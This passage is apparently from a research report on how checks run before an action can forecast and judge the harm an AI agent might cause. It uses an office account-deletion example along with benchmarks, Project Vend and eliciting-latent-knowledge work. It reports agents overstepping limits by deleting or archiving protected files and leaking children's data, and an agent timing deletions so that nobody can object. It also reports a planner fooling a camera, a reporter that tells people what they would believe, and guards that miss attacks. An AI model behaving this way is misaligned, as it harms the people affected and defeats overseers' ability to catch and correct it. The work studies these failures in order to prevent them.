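If the office agent deletes finance-02, the payment run will fail, whatever the reason for the deletion. The finance staff's response is harder to predict because it depends on whether they think the deletion was a mistake, a cost cut or an attack, what they want the account for, and what they expect the agent to delete next. An email explaining the deletion might change what the staff do, but the payment run would still fail. People can also respond before an action if they see it coming, and to the agent's general practice as well as to a single deletion.

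Suppose the agent has three ways to deal with the forty unused accounts. Afterward, the staff may carry on as before, or they may start sharing passwords so that nobody gets locked out again. The table shows how much each outcome is worth to the company, using invented values.

| Action | Staff carry on as before | Staff start sharing passwords |
|---|---|---|
| Delete all forty today | 10 | −10 |
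| Ask the owners, then delete | 6 | 4 |
| Delete nothing | 0 | 0 |

Deleting everything today is the best choice if the staff keep working as before and the worst if they respond by sharing passwords. If the chance of password sharing is *p* whatever the agent does, the expected value is 10 − 20*p* for deleting today and 6 − 2*p* for asking first, so deleting today is better only if *p* is below about 22%. But the chance probably depends on the action. If it is 50% after a surprise deletion and 5% after a polite question, the expected value is 0 for deleting today and 5.9 for asking first. The agent therefore has to forecast the response to each action separately.

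Leaving out people's responses can also cause false alarms. If an administrator would notice the deletion and restore finance-02 before the payment run, a check that leaves out the administrator will overestimate the harm.

### The Lucas critique and performative prediction

A world model usually learns how people behave from records of what they did. In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas argued that such records can mislead anyone planning something new. Economists at the time used past data to estimate how spending, prices and employment moved together, and used those estimates to predict the effects of new policies. Lucas pointed out that the people in the data had made their decisions under the old policies. They would decide differently under a new policy, so the estimates would no longer hold.

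The standard example is the Phillips curve, a past tendency for unemployment to be low when inflation was high. Governments seemed able to lower unemployment by accepting more inflation. But once people expect higher inflation, they allow for it when they set wages and prices, and the reduction in unemployment fades. Models built in the late 1960s failed to predict how the large deficits and rapid money growth of the 1970s would affect output, employment and prices.

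The office agent's use of login dates has the same weakness. People used to sign in only when they needed an account, so a recent login was good evidence of need. Once the staff learn that the agent deletes accounts after ninety idle days, some will sign in every month to protect accounts they don't need. The agent's model would still fit all the old records, but a recent login would be much weaker evidence that somebody needs the account. The Lucas critique doesn't give the size of such a change, and economists disagree about how much it matters in practice. If few staff hear about the deletions, the old pattern may hold well enough.

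*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) developed a related idea for machine learning. A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes a default more likely. The theory also covers people who game a model. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of a family that buys books after learning that a model uses the number of books at home to predict a student's success.

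Write *θ* for a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions. Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data come from a fixed source. Perdomo and colleagues replace that source with a map, *D*(*θ*), from the deployed model to the data it will then meet. If *ℓ*(*z*; *θ*) is the penalty for the model's error on case *z*, the performative risk is the average penalty on the data that the model itself brings about:

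*PR*(*θ*) = average of *ℓ*(*z*; *θ*), over cases *z* drawn from *D*(*θ*)

A model *θ*\* is a stable point if no other model would do better on the data that *θ*\* brings about:

average of *ℓ*(*z*; *θ*\*) ≤ average of *ℓ*(*z*; *θ*) for every *θ*, over cases *z* drawn from *D*(*θ*\*)

Retraining a model at a stable point gives the same model back. The paper illustrates this with a coin whose bias depends on the prediction, and the same equations can describe the bank. Suppose that 70% of a group of borrowers would default at ordinary interest rates, and that the true default rate rises by 0.2 percentage points for each point by which the bank's estimate exceeds 50%. A model fitted to past data predicts 70%, so the bank raises its interest rates, and 74% default. The model is retrained on the new data and predicts 74%, but 74.8% default. With repeated retraining, the prediction and the default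 rate both settle at 75%.

At the stable point the model is accurate, but the bank's use of its forecasts causes five defaults per hundred borrowers. A developer who looked only at accuracy would find nothing wrong. The stable point also doesn't have the lowest performative risk. If the penalty is the squared error, the risk is lowest when the model predicts 83%, which leads to a default rate of 77%. That prediction is less accurate, but it makes borrowers' behaviour more predictable, which lowers the average penalty by slightly more than the inaccuracy raises it. Training a model to minimize performative risk may therefore favour predictions that change people's behaviour.

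Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining reaches a stable point if the penalty is smooth and strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped) and if small changes to the model change the data only slightly. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. Retraining also can't serve as a check on harm before acting, because somebody has to suffer the harm first. The theory also assumes that using the same model always produces the same pattern of data, but staff who remember the last round of deletions will respond differently to the next.

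### Tests of whether language models predict people

A language model is trained on a great deal of writing about why people act as they do, so it might predict a reaction that appears in no company's records. In *Mental World Modeling*, Fei and Zhao (2026) tested eight models on 448 short scenes, most of them in text and the rest in images or video. For each scene, the model has to choose which of six actions a particular person is most likely to take next. In the paper's example, someone moves a woman's mug to a cabinet while she looks away. A model that tracks only objects would predict that she goes to the cabinet, but she will look where she left the mug.

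In Fei and Zhao's method, the language model first describes the physical scene and what each person believes, wants and feels. It then works out what the person in question can see and know. For each of the six actions, it predicts the next physical and mental states, and scores the action on whether the person would choose it, whether it is possible, and whether it is socially appropriate. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, which measure accuracy by counting both missed and mistaken choices.

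| How the model chose | Average of eight models | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| From the six actions alone, without the scene | 31.3 | 33.2 |
| Direct answer | 63.3 | 69.6 |
| Reasoning before answering | 74.6 | 79.2 |
| Majority vote of six reasoned answers | 77.9 | 83.6 |
| Full method | 87.9 | 90.7 |
| Full method without mental states | 75.8 | 80.1 |
| Full method without physical states | 71.4 | 78.0 |

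People scored 98.5. Without the mental states, the full method did slightly worse than a simple majority vote. The method helped most in scenes about relations between people, where GPT-5.6 Sol scored 66.5 when answering directly and 92.9 with the method.

Fei and Zhao also replaced GPT-5.6 Sol's intermediate predictions with human annotations, one stage at a time. Correcting the predicted next states helped most, raising the score from 90.7 to 94.2, while correcting the description of the present state raised it to 93.5. The two corrected scores differ by about three scenes, which is weak evidence that prediction is the harder stage. But the results do suggest that models make mistakes about how an action changes people's beliefs and plans, even when they have a written description of those beliefs.

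A pre-action check has a harder task, because it has no list of six possible reactions to choose from, and the harmful reaction may not be the most likely. Fei and Zhao's scoring would also cause trouble in a check, because it favours socially appropriate actions and scores as zero any action classed as unsafe or illegal. It would therefore tend to rule out the possibility that a customer lies or steals.

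A model can also correctly identify what someone believes and still not use it when judging their behaviour. *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026), a review, describes a test in which Mary takes a can of mouldy crisps to the supermarket cashier. The model must say whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay or report it, and whether paying was reasonable. In the original study, *SimpleToM* (2024), GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B were right about the person's knowledge more than 95% of the time, but right about whether the behaviour was reasonable only 10–25% of the time, far worse than guessing. They presumably judged people like Mary by what the reader knew. Those models are old, but Fei and Zhao found that newer ones also did better when they had to write down people's beliefs before answering.

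Predicting opponents in a game is closer to what an agent has to do, because the prediction guides the agent's own choices. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had models from four families play two economic games against opponents of varying sophistication, and compared the models with 251 people. The models' choices suggested that they were inferring their opponents' intentions, but this ability varied markedly with developer and model size.

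In *CivWorldBench* (2026), language models advise agents in a strategy game with several players. By the benchmark's estimates, advice from Opus and Sol improved decisions more than Kimi's did, although Kimi was better at forecasting from past patterns. Opus and Sol were better at inferring beliefs and predicting which way an intervention would push events. This fits Lucas's point that a good fit to past behaviour is a poor guide to the effects of a new action. But even Sol misjudged an opponent in one case, recommending a tax increase to pay for defences against an attack that never came. The increase slowed the player's research.

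### Simulated users and real ones

A check could also use a language model to simulate the people an action affects, as an emulator simulates the software. Tests of customer-service agents already simulate customers this way, so researchers have been able to compare simulated customers with real people.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 language models play the customer in the same 165 airline and retail tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. It succeeded more often with most general-purpose simulators than with people.

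The simulated customers were more cooperative than people. They tended to give their details at the start, while people often gave only part of what the agent needed. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people, and 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. When something went wrong, GPT-4o changed its approach more often, while people were more likely to blame the agent.

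The agent succeeded less often with four models specially trained to imitate users or human conversation than it did with people. Zhou and colleagues think this happened because the models had trouble following the task instructions, since their behaviour was not especially realistic. More capable models were not reliably more realistic. In a small trial, telling GPT-5-mini how real customers behave made some features of its behaviour more lifelike but reduced its overall resemblance to people. The comparison is limited because the people were paid volunteers acting out a role, and because the automatic scores often differed from their judgements of whether the agent had succeeded.

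Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found less uniform results on 18 retail tasks with GPT-4o as the agent. On tasks where the agent had succeeded with simulated customers 60% of the time, it succeeded with American participants 39% of the time. But on the hardest tasks, where it had always failed with simulated customers, it succeeded with 31% of participants. Part of this pattern may be chance, because the researchers graded each task's difficulty from only five simulated runs. The simulated customers were again more polite than people and asked more questions.

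The simulation's accuracy depended on who the real customers were. Agents succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The average gap between simulated and real success rates was 11.7 percentage points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. A simulated user may therefore predict some people's responses much better than others'.

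Simulation can work well enough when the question is simple. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025), simulated shoppers resembled real ones in whether they finished the task and what they decided to buy, but they captured people's emotional and critical reactions less well. A check on finance-02 depends more on those reactions. A simulated finance clerk would probably write to the help desk with the account name and a clear description of the problem, while a real one might borrow a colleague's password and say nothing.

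### Project Vend

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, who were Anthropic employees and often tried to trick it. They persuaded it to give out many discount codes, and others then used those discounts to bargain down their own prices. It also gave some items away and sold metal cubes at a loss. Each concession gave customers a reason to ask for another, and the shop lost money.

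Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which the agent, with newer models and better tools, largely stopped losing money but was still easy to fool. During a vote on a name for a second agent, which was to act as the shop's chief executive, one employee claimed that his whole part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg". The shop agent believed him without evidence. When someone then suggested changing the name to "Big Mihir", it announced that an employee named Mihir had become the actual chief executive. When somebody reported shoplifting, it proposed messaging the unknown thieves to ask them to pay.

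The customers' behavior also changed over time. They asked for fewer discounts, partly because they had moved on to other tricks, such as trying to buy gold bars below the market price. A model fitted to first-phase requests would have prepared the shop for discount-seekers but not for the false vote.

The second agent, which reviewed the first one's financial decisions, was a weak safeguard. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. It approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic notes that the two agents ran on the same model and shared many blind spots. An agent that checks its own plans also has the same blind spots as the planner, because it is the planner.

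Other people's responses also prevented some harm. The two agents were about to agree to a contract to buy onions later at a fixed price, but they cancelled it when an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes an account of an agent-run café where the agent ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. When the agent suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, the staff pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. People caught these mistakes about the law and the equipment because they saw the plans in time. Nobody would have that chance if an agent deleted an account in one command.

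### Failing to foresee a reaction and ignoring it

An agent may cause a bad reaction either because it didn't expect one or because it expected one and acted anyway. In the password example, one agent might estimate a 5% chance of password sharing whatever it does. It then calculates that deleting everything today is worth 9 and asking first is worth 5.9, so it deletes the accounts and is surprised by the result. Another agent might correctly estimate a 50% chance of password sharing after a surprise deletion, but delete the accounts anyway because its instructions mention only the number of accounts removed. The staff react the same way in both cases, so an observer can't tell from the outcome alone which mistake the agent made.

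A forecast recorded before the action would help show whether the agent failed to foresee people's reaction or foresaw it and acted anyway. Without one, a tester can tell the agent how people are likely to react and see whether it changes its plan. If it does, it probably hadn't foreseen the reaction. If it doesn't, poor foresight was not the only problem. The agent may have disregarded the reaction, but it may also have disbelieved or forgotten the warning.

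In the first phase of Project Vend, a customer told the AI agent running a shop that it was selling Coke Zero for $3 beside a staff fridge where it was free. The agent kept the price. When an employee asked why it gave Anthropic staff a discount even though they made up 99% of its customers, the agent agreed that this was a good point and announced an end to discount codes, but it started offering them again within days. It had the relevant facts about its customers both times, so a better forecast of their behaviour might not have helped. This doesn't prove that the agent was indifferent to losing money, because Anthropic reports that it had substantial trouble with learning and memory, and suspects that its training to be helpful made it too willing to grant requests.

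A more accurate model of people would help an agent that considers their reactions but predicts them badly. It would not make an agent that is indifferent to those reactions more careful, and could make it better at getting around people. An office agent that cared only about the number of deletions might use such a model to schedule them for a holiday weekend, when nobody would be there to object.

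## Harm that is forecast but not recognized

An agent can predict every effect of an action correctly and still cause harm if it doesn't recognize the predicted outcome as harmful. Suppose one of the forty unused accounts belonged to a former employee. The office agent predicts that deleting the account will erase her files and sees nothing wrong with that, because companies routinely delete the files of people who have left. But a customer is suing the company over a project she ran, and the company must keep the files as evidence.

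Here the world model *W* is right and the harm function *H* is wrong. The agent predicts with probability 1 that the files will be gone, but it gives that state no chance of being harmful, so its estimated probability of harm, *p̂*, is 1 × 0 = 0. The correct value is 1 × 1 = 1. A better world model would leave the estimate at 0, and even the strictest gate would allow the deletion.

A tester can find out why a check allowed a harmful action by giving it an accurate description of what the action will do. The check will then block the action if its only error was a wrong forecast, but will still allow it if it fails to recognize the outcome as harmful.

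### Harms that no rule covers

A check that compares its forecast with written policies, as SafePred does, can recognize only the harms those policies cover. The company's rules might protect customer records and shared folders but omit a former employee's files.

Rules also tend to list what an agent must not do, while some harm comes from what it fails to do. Deleting the account would be harmless if the agent first copied the files to the legal department's archive. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "unfulfilled obligation" for a required safety step that the agent has not taken. In one of the paper's examples, a coding agent added a working "remember me" option to a website's login but never made the server reject expired sessions, so an old login cookie stayed valid for too long.

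In programming tasks where GLM-5.3's code worked, the agent left an obligation unfulfilled in 57% of cases and took a forbidden action in 30%. These percentages are approximate because a language model sorted the failures into the two groups. Still, a check for forbidden actions alone would probably miss much of the harm, even if the check never made a mistake.

### Context missing from the forecast

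The forecast "her files will be gone" is the same whether or not a lawsuit requires the files to be kept. A forecast that a folder of photos will become public doesn't show who owns the photos or whether the people in them agreed. If a state is everything that affects what happens next, the lawsuit is part of the state. But an agent will include the lawsuit in its forecast only if it already suspects that legal duties matter, so poor judgment can also make the forecast less complete.

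*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tests whether agents respect requirements that users leave unsaid. Each of its 205 scenarios gives an agent a simple request on a simulated iPhone. The agent can look up the relevant facts but isn't told to. One language model simulates the phone from a written specification, and another checks the agent's actions and the phone's final state against a list of criteria.

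One scenario closely resembles the lawsuit example. The user asks the agent to archive old documents, and some files' details include the status "pending_legal". In 68% of the attempts that Sirdeshmukh and Wetter describe, the agent archived the files without reading those details. In another scenario, the agent must export a youth team's roster for a tournament organizer. Agents sent every field, including the children's home addresses and their parents' phone numbers. This is closer to a pure failure of judgment, because it is easy to predict what an export of every field will contain.

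The best of 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, met all the criteria in 48.3% of scenarios. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest in the scenarios about irreversible harm, at 50%. Allowing six models more reasoning barely helped, changing their overall scores by between −3.4 and +1.5 percentage points.

Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept only scenarios that at least one leading model had failed, so these scores don't measure how often agents overlook such requirements in ordinary use. The agents also couldn't ask the user questions, though asking would often have been sensible. The scores combine agents that never looked up a fact with agents that saw it but missed its importance. These failures are hard to separate because an agent that doesn't know legal status matters has no reason to look it up.

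### The diamond and the camera

A forecast may also contain only what a sensor or a tool message would show. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this general problem with a camera pointed at a diamond in a vault. A model predicts what the camera will show after any series of actions, and a planner looks for a series that leads to a picture people like. One plan keeps a thief out, while another lets the thief take the diamond and feeds the camera a fake image. Both plans lead to the same predicted picture, so a person who sees only that picture can't choose between them, however good their judgment.

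The prediction model may still hold the missing fact somewhere in its internal state, since it had to account for the theft and the fake image to predict the picture. The problem is how to get that fact out. An obvious approach is to train a second model, called a reporter, to read the internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People would train it on cases where they know the answer, but two very different reporters would get all of those cases right:

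- A direct translator answers according to what the prediction model's internal state represents.
- A human simulator works out what a person watching the camera would believe, and gives that as the answer.

A model that reports what it knows and one that says what people would believe give different answers only when camera footage is misleading, and people can't supply correct answers for cases in which they are fooled themselves. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* illustrates the second kind of model with an imagined chatbot that always gives the answer a person is most likely to believe, so it answers yes when someone asks whether it is now completely honest.

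Adding more cameras and other sensors would make tampering harder, but a planner that searches widely for good-looking outcomes may find a plan that fools all of them. Another proposal is to prefer the simpler reporter, in the hope that translating is simpler than simulating a person. That may be false if the prediction model represents the world very differently from human concepts.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, which discuss proposals from a contest on the problem, include a third reply. In two worlds that look identical on camera, one with the diamond safe and one with it stolen, a human simulator has to give the same answers, while a direct translator can give different ones. Training could therefore reward reporters whose answers differ. But a reporter could earn that reward by varying its answers with some irrelevant detail of the internal state, without ever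 mentioning the theft.

Some researchers look inside the model instead of relying on its answers. EleutherAI's project page *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* notes that people usually find out what a model represents by asking it, and that no sure method exists. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) describes a safety monitor that calculates its score from a model's internal states and ignores the label the model would write. But if people's labels determine how such a score works, the original problem remains in cases that people would label wrongly.

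The office agent can run into a simple version of the problem without any thief. Suppose one of the forty accounts sends the alerts when a scheduled job fails. After the deletion, the alerts page will be empty, just as it would be if every job were working. A developer can have the emulator predict what will change in the system as well as what the page will show. In EnvSimBench, emulators often reported the system changes incorrectly because they failed to work them out. Christiano and colleagues are concerned with a model that correctly predicts the change but still gives the answer a person would expect.

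### Small harms that add up

Suppose the check counts a loss as harmful only if it is at least $1,000. Each deletion costs the company about $200 of somebody's time, perhaps to rebuild a contact list or find an old template, so the check allows all forty and the company loses about $8,000. The forecast for each deletion was correct, but the check mistakenly compared each predicted state only with the one just before it, not with the state before the first deletion.

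According to *PASTABench* (2026), existing guard models (which judge whether an agent is behaving safely) typically consider each decision on its own, so they have difficulty detecting risks that build up from harmless-looking steps. A check could keep a running total of the harm or judge all forty deletions as one action. A total works well for money or lost time, but other harms don't add up as simply. For example, an agent might release a person's age, employer and street in separate messages, none of which identifies the person until somebody combines them.

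### Judging complete records

The most direct way to test judgment is to give a model a complete record of what an agent did and ask whether the agent acted unsafely, since the model then has no actions left to predict. *R-Judge* (2024) was an early benchmark that did this, with safety labels from human annotators. *AgentAuditor* (2025) reports that it has 569 records, averaging just 206 words. The benchmark is fairly easy for recent models. GPT-5.2 gets 90.8% right, and a small guard model, *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), gets 92.2%.

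Longer records are much harder to classify. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 synthetic records that average nearly 4,000 tokens, and about half of them are unsafe. In some, a risk appears early but does harm only several turns later. Accuracy on this set fell to 69.0% for GPT-5.2 and 72.4% for AgentDoG 1.5. The last column of the table is calculated from the published precision and recall.

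| Judge | Accuracy | Unsafe records flagged | Safe records flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 73.7% | 87.1% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.5% | 73.8% | 23% |
| GPT-5.2 | 69.0% | 79.3% | 41% |
| Qwen3-235B | 59.2% | 63.8% | 45% |
| AgentDoG, first version | 64.0% | 88.9% | 61% |

The judges that caught most of the unsafe records also flagged many safe ones. Judges could correctly label a record unsafe but misidentify the harm. For unsafe records, GPT-5.4 picked the right kind of harm from ten categories only 30.2% of the time. Four models that Li and colleagues examined more closely did worst on diffuse harms, identifying psychological harm in at most 16% of the cases where it was the main one. Some categories overlap, though, and each record has only one official answer. Human annotators agreed only 67.3% of the time on a related question, how the agent's behaviour had gone wrong.

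Newer models still have trouble recognizing omissions. Feng and colleagues gave 14 models 240 full records of coding agents' work. In half of them, the agent had left out steps it was obliged to take. Claude Opus 4.8 flagged 93% of the records with missing steps but listed only 49% of the steps themselves. It also reported missing steps in 21% of the records that had none. The three guard models found at most 5.6% of the missing steps. Five of the general models found 43% on average when no more than four actions followed the point where the first obligation arose, and 25% when more than sixteen did.

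A check before an action has less information than these judges had, because it relies on a forecast instead of a record. The judges' poor results on complete records therefore suggest that better forecasts alone would leave many harms unrecognized.

### JANUS: training prediction and judgment together

Xiong, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *JANUS*, trained one small model to do both jobs, and rewarded its forecasts partly for how much they helped its verdicts. The training data came from simulated agent sessions, which the researchers cut at important decisions. GPT-5.5 labelled the part before each cut as safe, unsafe or potentially unsafe, and summarized what happened afterward. Training on each of the 75,180 examples works as follows:

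1. The model reads the user's request and the session so far, and writes eight short forecasts. Its instructions ask for the neutral style of an activity log and forbid words such as "harmful".
2. For each forecast, the same model writes eight verdicts, using the request, the session and the forecast.
3. Each verdict earns up to 0.9 for the right label and 0.1 for the right format.
4. Each forecast earns a reward that depends on its accuracy and on its verdicts:

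reward = 0.5 × similarity to what happened + 0.5 × average reward of its eight verdicts

The second half of that formula encourages the model to predict the details a judge needs. A forecast that deleting the account will free disk space and produce a success message would be accurate, but one that mentions the former employee's files would be more useful to the judge.

Xiong and colleagues tested the finished guard on four benchmarks, with Qwen3-32B as the agent. Many of the cases involve hostile users or planted instructions. On average, the attack or other unsafe behaviour succeeded in 39.7% of cases without a guard, 23.0% with six other defences and 7.1% with the new guard. With the new guard, the agent completed 68.0% of harmless tasks on one benchmark, AgentDojo, the same share as without a guard.

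They then changed parts of the method. The table gives the average attack success rate on three of the benchmarks, along with the share of harmless AgentDojo tasks completed.

| Version of the guard | Attack success | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 7.2% | 68.0% |
| Full method, given the true future | 5.2% | 68.0% |
| Full training, but no forecast in use | 12.3% | 55.7% |
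| No training in forecasting | 14.9% | 52.6% |
| Forecasts rewarded only for accuracy | 14.5% | 35.1% |
| Forecasts rewarded only for helping verdicts | 12.9% | 39.2% |
| Prediction and judgment trained separately | 25.4% | 63.9% |

The second row comes close to the test described at the start of this section. The guard still let through 5.2% of attacks when it was given a summary of what would really happen in place of its own forecast, so a perfect forecast would have removed only about a quarter of the remaining failures. Rewarding forecasts only for accuracy gave almost no more protection than omitting forecast training, and the agent completed far fewer harmless tasks. But Xiong and colleagues trained each version only once, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. The results are also little guide to a harm like the lost evidence, where nobody is attacking and the session contains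 no sign of danger.

### Naming the harm and going ahead

The guard may have recognized the harm in some of the second row's failures. It stops the agent only when its verdict is "unsafe", so an action it judges "potentially unsafe" goes ahead even though the guard has identified a risk.

An agent can correctly predict what an action will do without recognizing that the result is harmful. For example, an office agent might write "this deletes a former employee's files, as requested" and delete the account, without recognizing that the files may be evidence in a lawsuit. Another agent might write "these files may be evidence in a lawsuit" and delete the account anyway. The second agent recognized the possible harm, so it needs either a different rule for when a predicted harm should block an action or different priorities.

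The agent's written reasoning is the easiest evidence to use, but it can mislead. An agent that doesn't mention the lawsuit may still have information about it. To check, a tester can show the same model the same forecast and ask it to judge the deletion as if another agent had proposed it. If the model then identifies the harm, it had the knowledge to recognize the harm but failed to apply it during the task.

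### Longer rules, separate judges and people

A rule takes little compute to run and is easy to inspect, and it would have saved the files if somebody had thought of it. But hand-written rules do badly in unfamiliar cases. *AgentTrust* (2026) reports that on cases unlike those its rules were written for, the rules were 48% accurate, while a strong general model acting as judge was about 84–85% accurate and blocked almost nothing harmless. On familiar cases, the judge alone did no better than the rules at giving exactly the right verdict. A longer list of rules is probably most useful when the rules tell the agent what to look up. For example, "Search the legal department's list before deleting an account" works even for lawsuits that nobody knew about when they wrote the rule.

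A separate judge can recognize harms that no rule covers, and training it for the task can help a great deal. In *BraveGuard* (2026), ordinary guard models caught 20–29% of unsafe computer-use sessions by agents, while models trained on sessions BraveGuard generated caught 82–92%. Feng and colleagues trained a small model on 40,000 synthetic examples, and it found 57.5% of missing steps, more than any of the larger models. When it advised a coding agent, the agent securely completed 15.1% of tasks, up from 6.5%, but most tasks were still unfinished or insecure. Judges can also apply fixed standards of what is dangerous, a problem that *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) examines in both general models and specialized safety judges. Training also can't supply facts specific to one case, such as this company's lawsuit.

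The company's lawyers know about the case. They can't review every action an agent takes, but they could read a list of forty accounts in a few minutes. The agent has to ask the right people, because the manager who requested the clean-up may know nothing about the case. It also has to include its forecast in the question. If it only asks "May I delete forty unused accounts?", someone might quickly say yes. A lawyer would have the information needed to object if the agent asked, "Deleting these accounts will permanently erase the files of five former employees. Does anyone need to keep them?" None of these benchmarks measured how much harm such questions would prevent, or how soon people would begin to approve them without reading.

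## Risk estimates that do not match how often harm occurs

An agent that predicts the right outcomes and recognizes the harmful ones still has to estimate how likely they are. Suppose that deleting an unused account saves a company $200 but could cause a loss of $100,000. If the agent puts the risk at 0.1%, it calculates an expected loss of $100 and deletes the account. If 1% of such deletions actually cause the loss, the expected loss is $1,000, and the agent should leave the account alone. The deletion is worthwhile only if the risk is below 0.2%, so an error of less than one percentage point can reverse the decision.

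### Measuring calibration

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as its probabilities imply. Of the actions it gives a 10% chance of harm, one in ten should cause harm. Nobody can check this from a single action, because the harm either happens or it doesn't. The table shows ten invented forecasts.

| Forecast of harm | What happened | Number of actions | Squared error of each forecast |
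|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | No harm | 4 | (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 |
| 10% | Harm | 1 | (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 |
| 60% | No harm | 1 | (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 |
| 60% | Harm | 4 | (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 |

To find the expected calibration error (ECE), a tester groups forecasts with similar probabilities and compares each group's average forecast with how often harm occurred. The ECE is the average gap, weighted by group size. Harm followed one of the five 10% forecasts (20%) and four of the five 60% forecasts (80%), so the gaps are 10 and 20 points and the ECE is 15 points. The Brier score is the average squared difference between each forecast and its outcome, counted as 1 if harm occurred and 0 if it didn't. For these forecasts it is (0.04 + 0.81 + 0.36 + 0.64) / 10 = 0.185. Lower scores are better on both measures.

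A forecaster that gave all ten actions a 50% chance of harm would have an ECE of zero, because half of them caused harm. But its forecasts would not help an agent choose between actions. The Brier score would rise to 0.25, because it also depends on how well the forecasts separate harmful actions from harmless ones. A third measure, AUROC, covers only that separation. It is the chance that a random harmful action got a higher forecast than a random harmless one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and the forecasts in the table score 0.8. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, note that the ECE also depends on how the tester groups the forecasts, so a different grouping can change which method looks best.

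### Rare and severe harms

A model can be calibrated overall and still be badly wrong about the actions that matter most. Suppose an agent deletes 10,000 accounts, estimating a 0.1% risk of harm for each, and ten of the deletions cause harm. Its estimates are exactly right on average. But 100 of the accounts belong to the finance department, and one of those deletions causes harm, a rate of 1%. The agent deleted the finance accounts to save $20,000, and that one harm costs the company $100,000. The other nine harms are minor and occur among the remaining 9,900 accounts.

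This error has little effect on the usual measures. If the true risk for finance accounts is 1%, correcting those 100 forecasts would improve the expected Brier score by less than one millionth. Even if the tester put them in a group of their own, they would add only 0.009 percentage points to the ECE, because they make up 1% of the forecasts. Scoring the severe cases separately would help, but one harm in 100 deletions is weak evidence, because even at a true risk of 0.1% there would be about a 10% chance of seeing at least one.

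A model that is accurate overall can also make many confident errors. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) therefore counts how often guard models are wrong with more than 90% confidence. Qwen3Guard, one of the most accurate, made substantially more of these errors than the paper's own model. *HB-PVI* (2026) reports an extreme case from outside agent research. It predicts whether personalizing an activity-recognition model will make it worse. For one kind of adjustment, the group with the highest predicted risk had an average forecast of about 88%, but the adjustment made the model worse only about 13% of the time, less often than in any other group.

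### Four ways to get a number from a language model

The simplest way to get a risk estimate from a model is to ask for one. This takes little compute and works with any model, but the answer is generated text, with no link to how often harm occurs unless training has created one. Lin and colleagues cite early evidence that training on human feedback can make such answers more overconfident.

Another way to estimate risk is to ask the model the same question many times and count the answers. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the share of answers that match the most common one, and notes that such scores are often better calibrated than the confidence a model states. These scores measure how consistent the model's answers are. If the model doesn't know that the payment run uses finance-02, it may leave the payment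 run out of every forecast, which gives an estimated risk of zero. Small samples also can't measure small risks. *No Answer Needed* (2025) puts the usual number at 10 to 20 answers. Even if a model predicted a harmful outcome in 0.1% of its forecasts, 98% of samples of 20 forecasts would not include that outcome.

A developer can also read the probability that the model gives to a particular word, such as "yes" in reply to "Is this action harmful?" This probability measures how likely the model is to write the word. Many commercial models don't reveal it, as *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) points out. In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026), Qwen2.5-32B faced 252 conflicts between its goal and avoiding harm. The probability it gave to the harmful choice almost exactly matched how often it went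 on to act harmfully. Such a probability can predict what the model will do, but it doesn't measure how often the action would do damage.

Token probabilities are even less useful as risk estimates when the model reasons first, probably because the reasoning has settled the verdict before the model writes it. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) found that 99.8% of a reasoning guard's scores were at zero or one, which left almost no room to choose a threshold. A guard that wrote only a label had an expected calibration error of 4.3 points.

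The remaining option is to train a separate predictor on past cases. *No Answer Needed* trains one on a model's internal activity to predict, before the model writes anything, whether it will answer correctly. Training takes less than three minutes on an ordinary processor, but the developer needs access to the model's internals. Such a predictor estimates whatever its training labels record. The labels for *ProbGuard* (2026) come from repeatedly sampling a language model's output, so its risk score estimates how often the model will write something unsafe. To estimate how often deletions cause losses, a predictor would need training records of deletions and their outcomes.

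### Agents' estimates of their own success

Most research on agents' confidence measures whether they expect to complete a task, not whether they expect to cause harm. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their chances of success before attempting 1,140 short programming tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, although most could tell easier tasks from harder ones better than chance.

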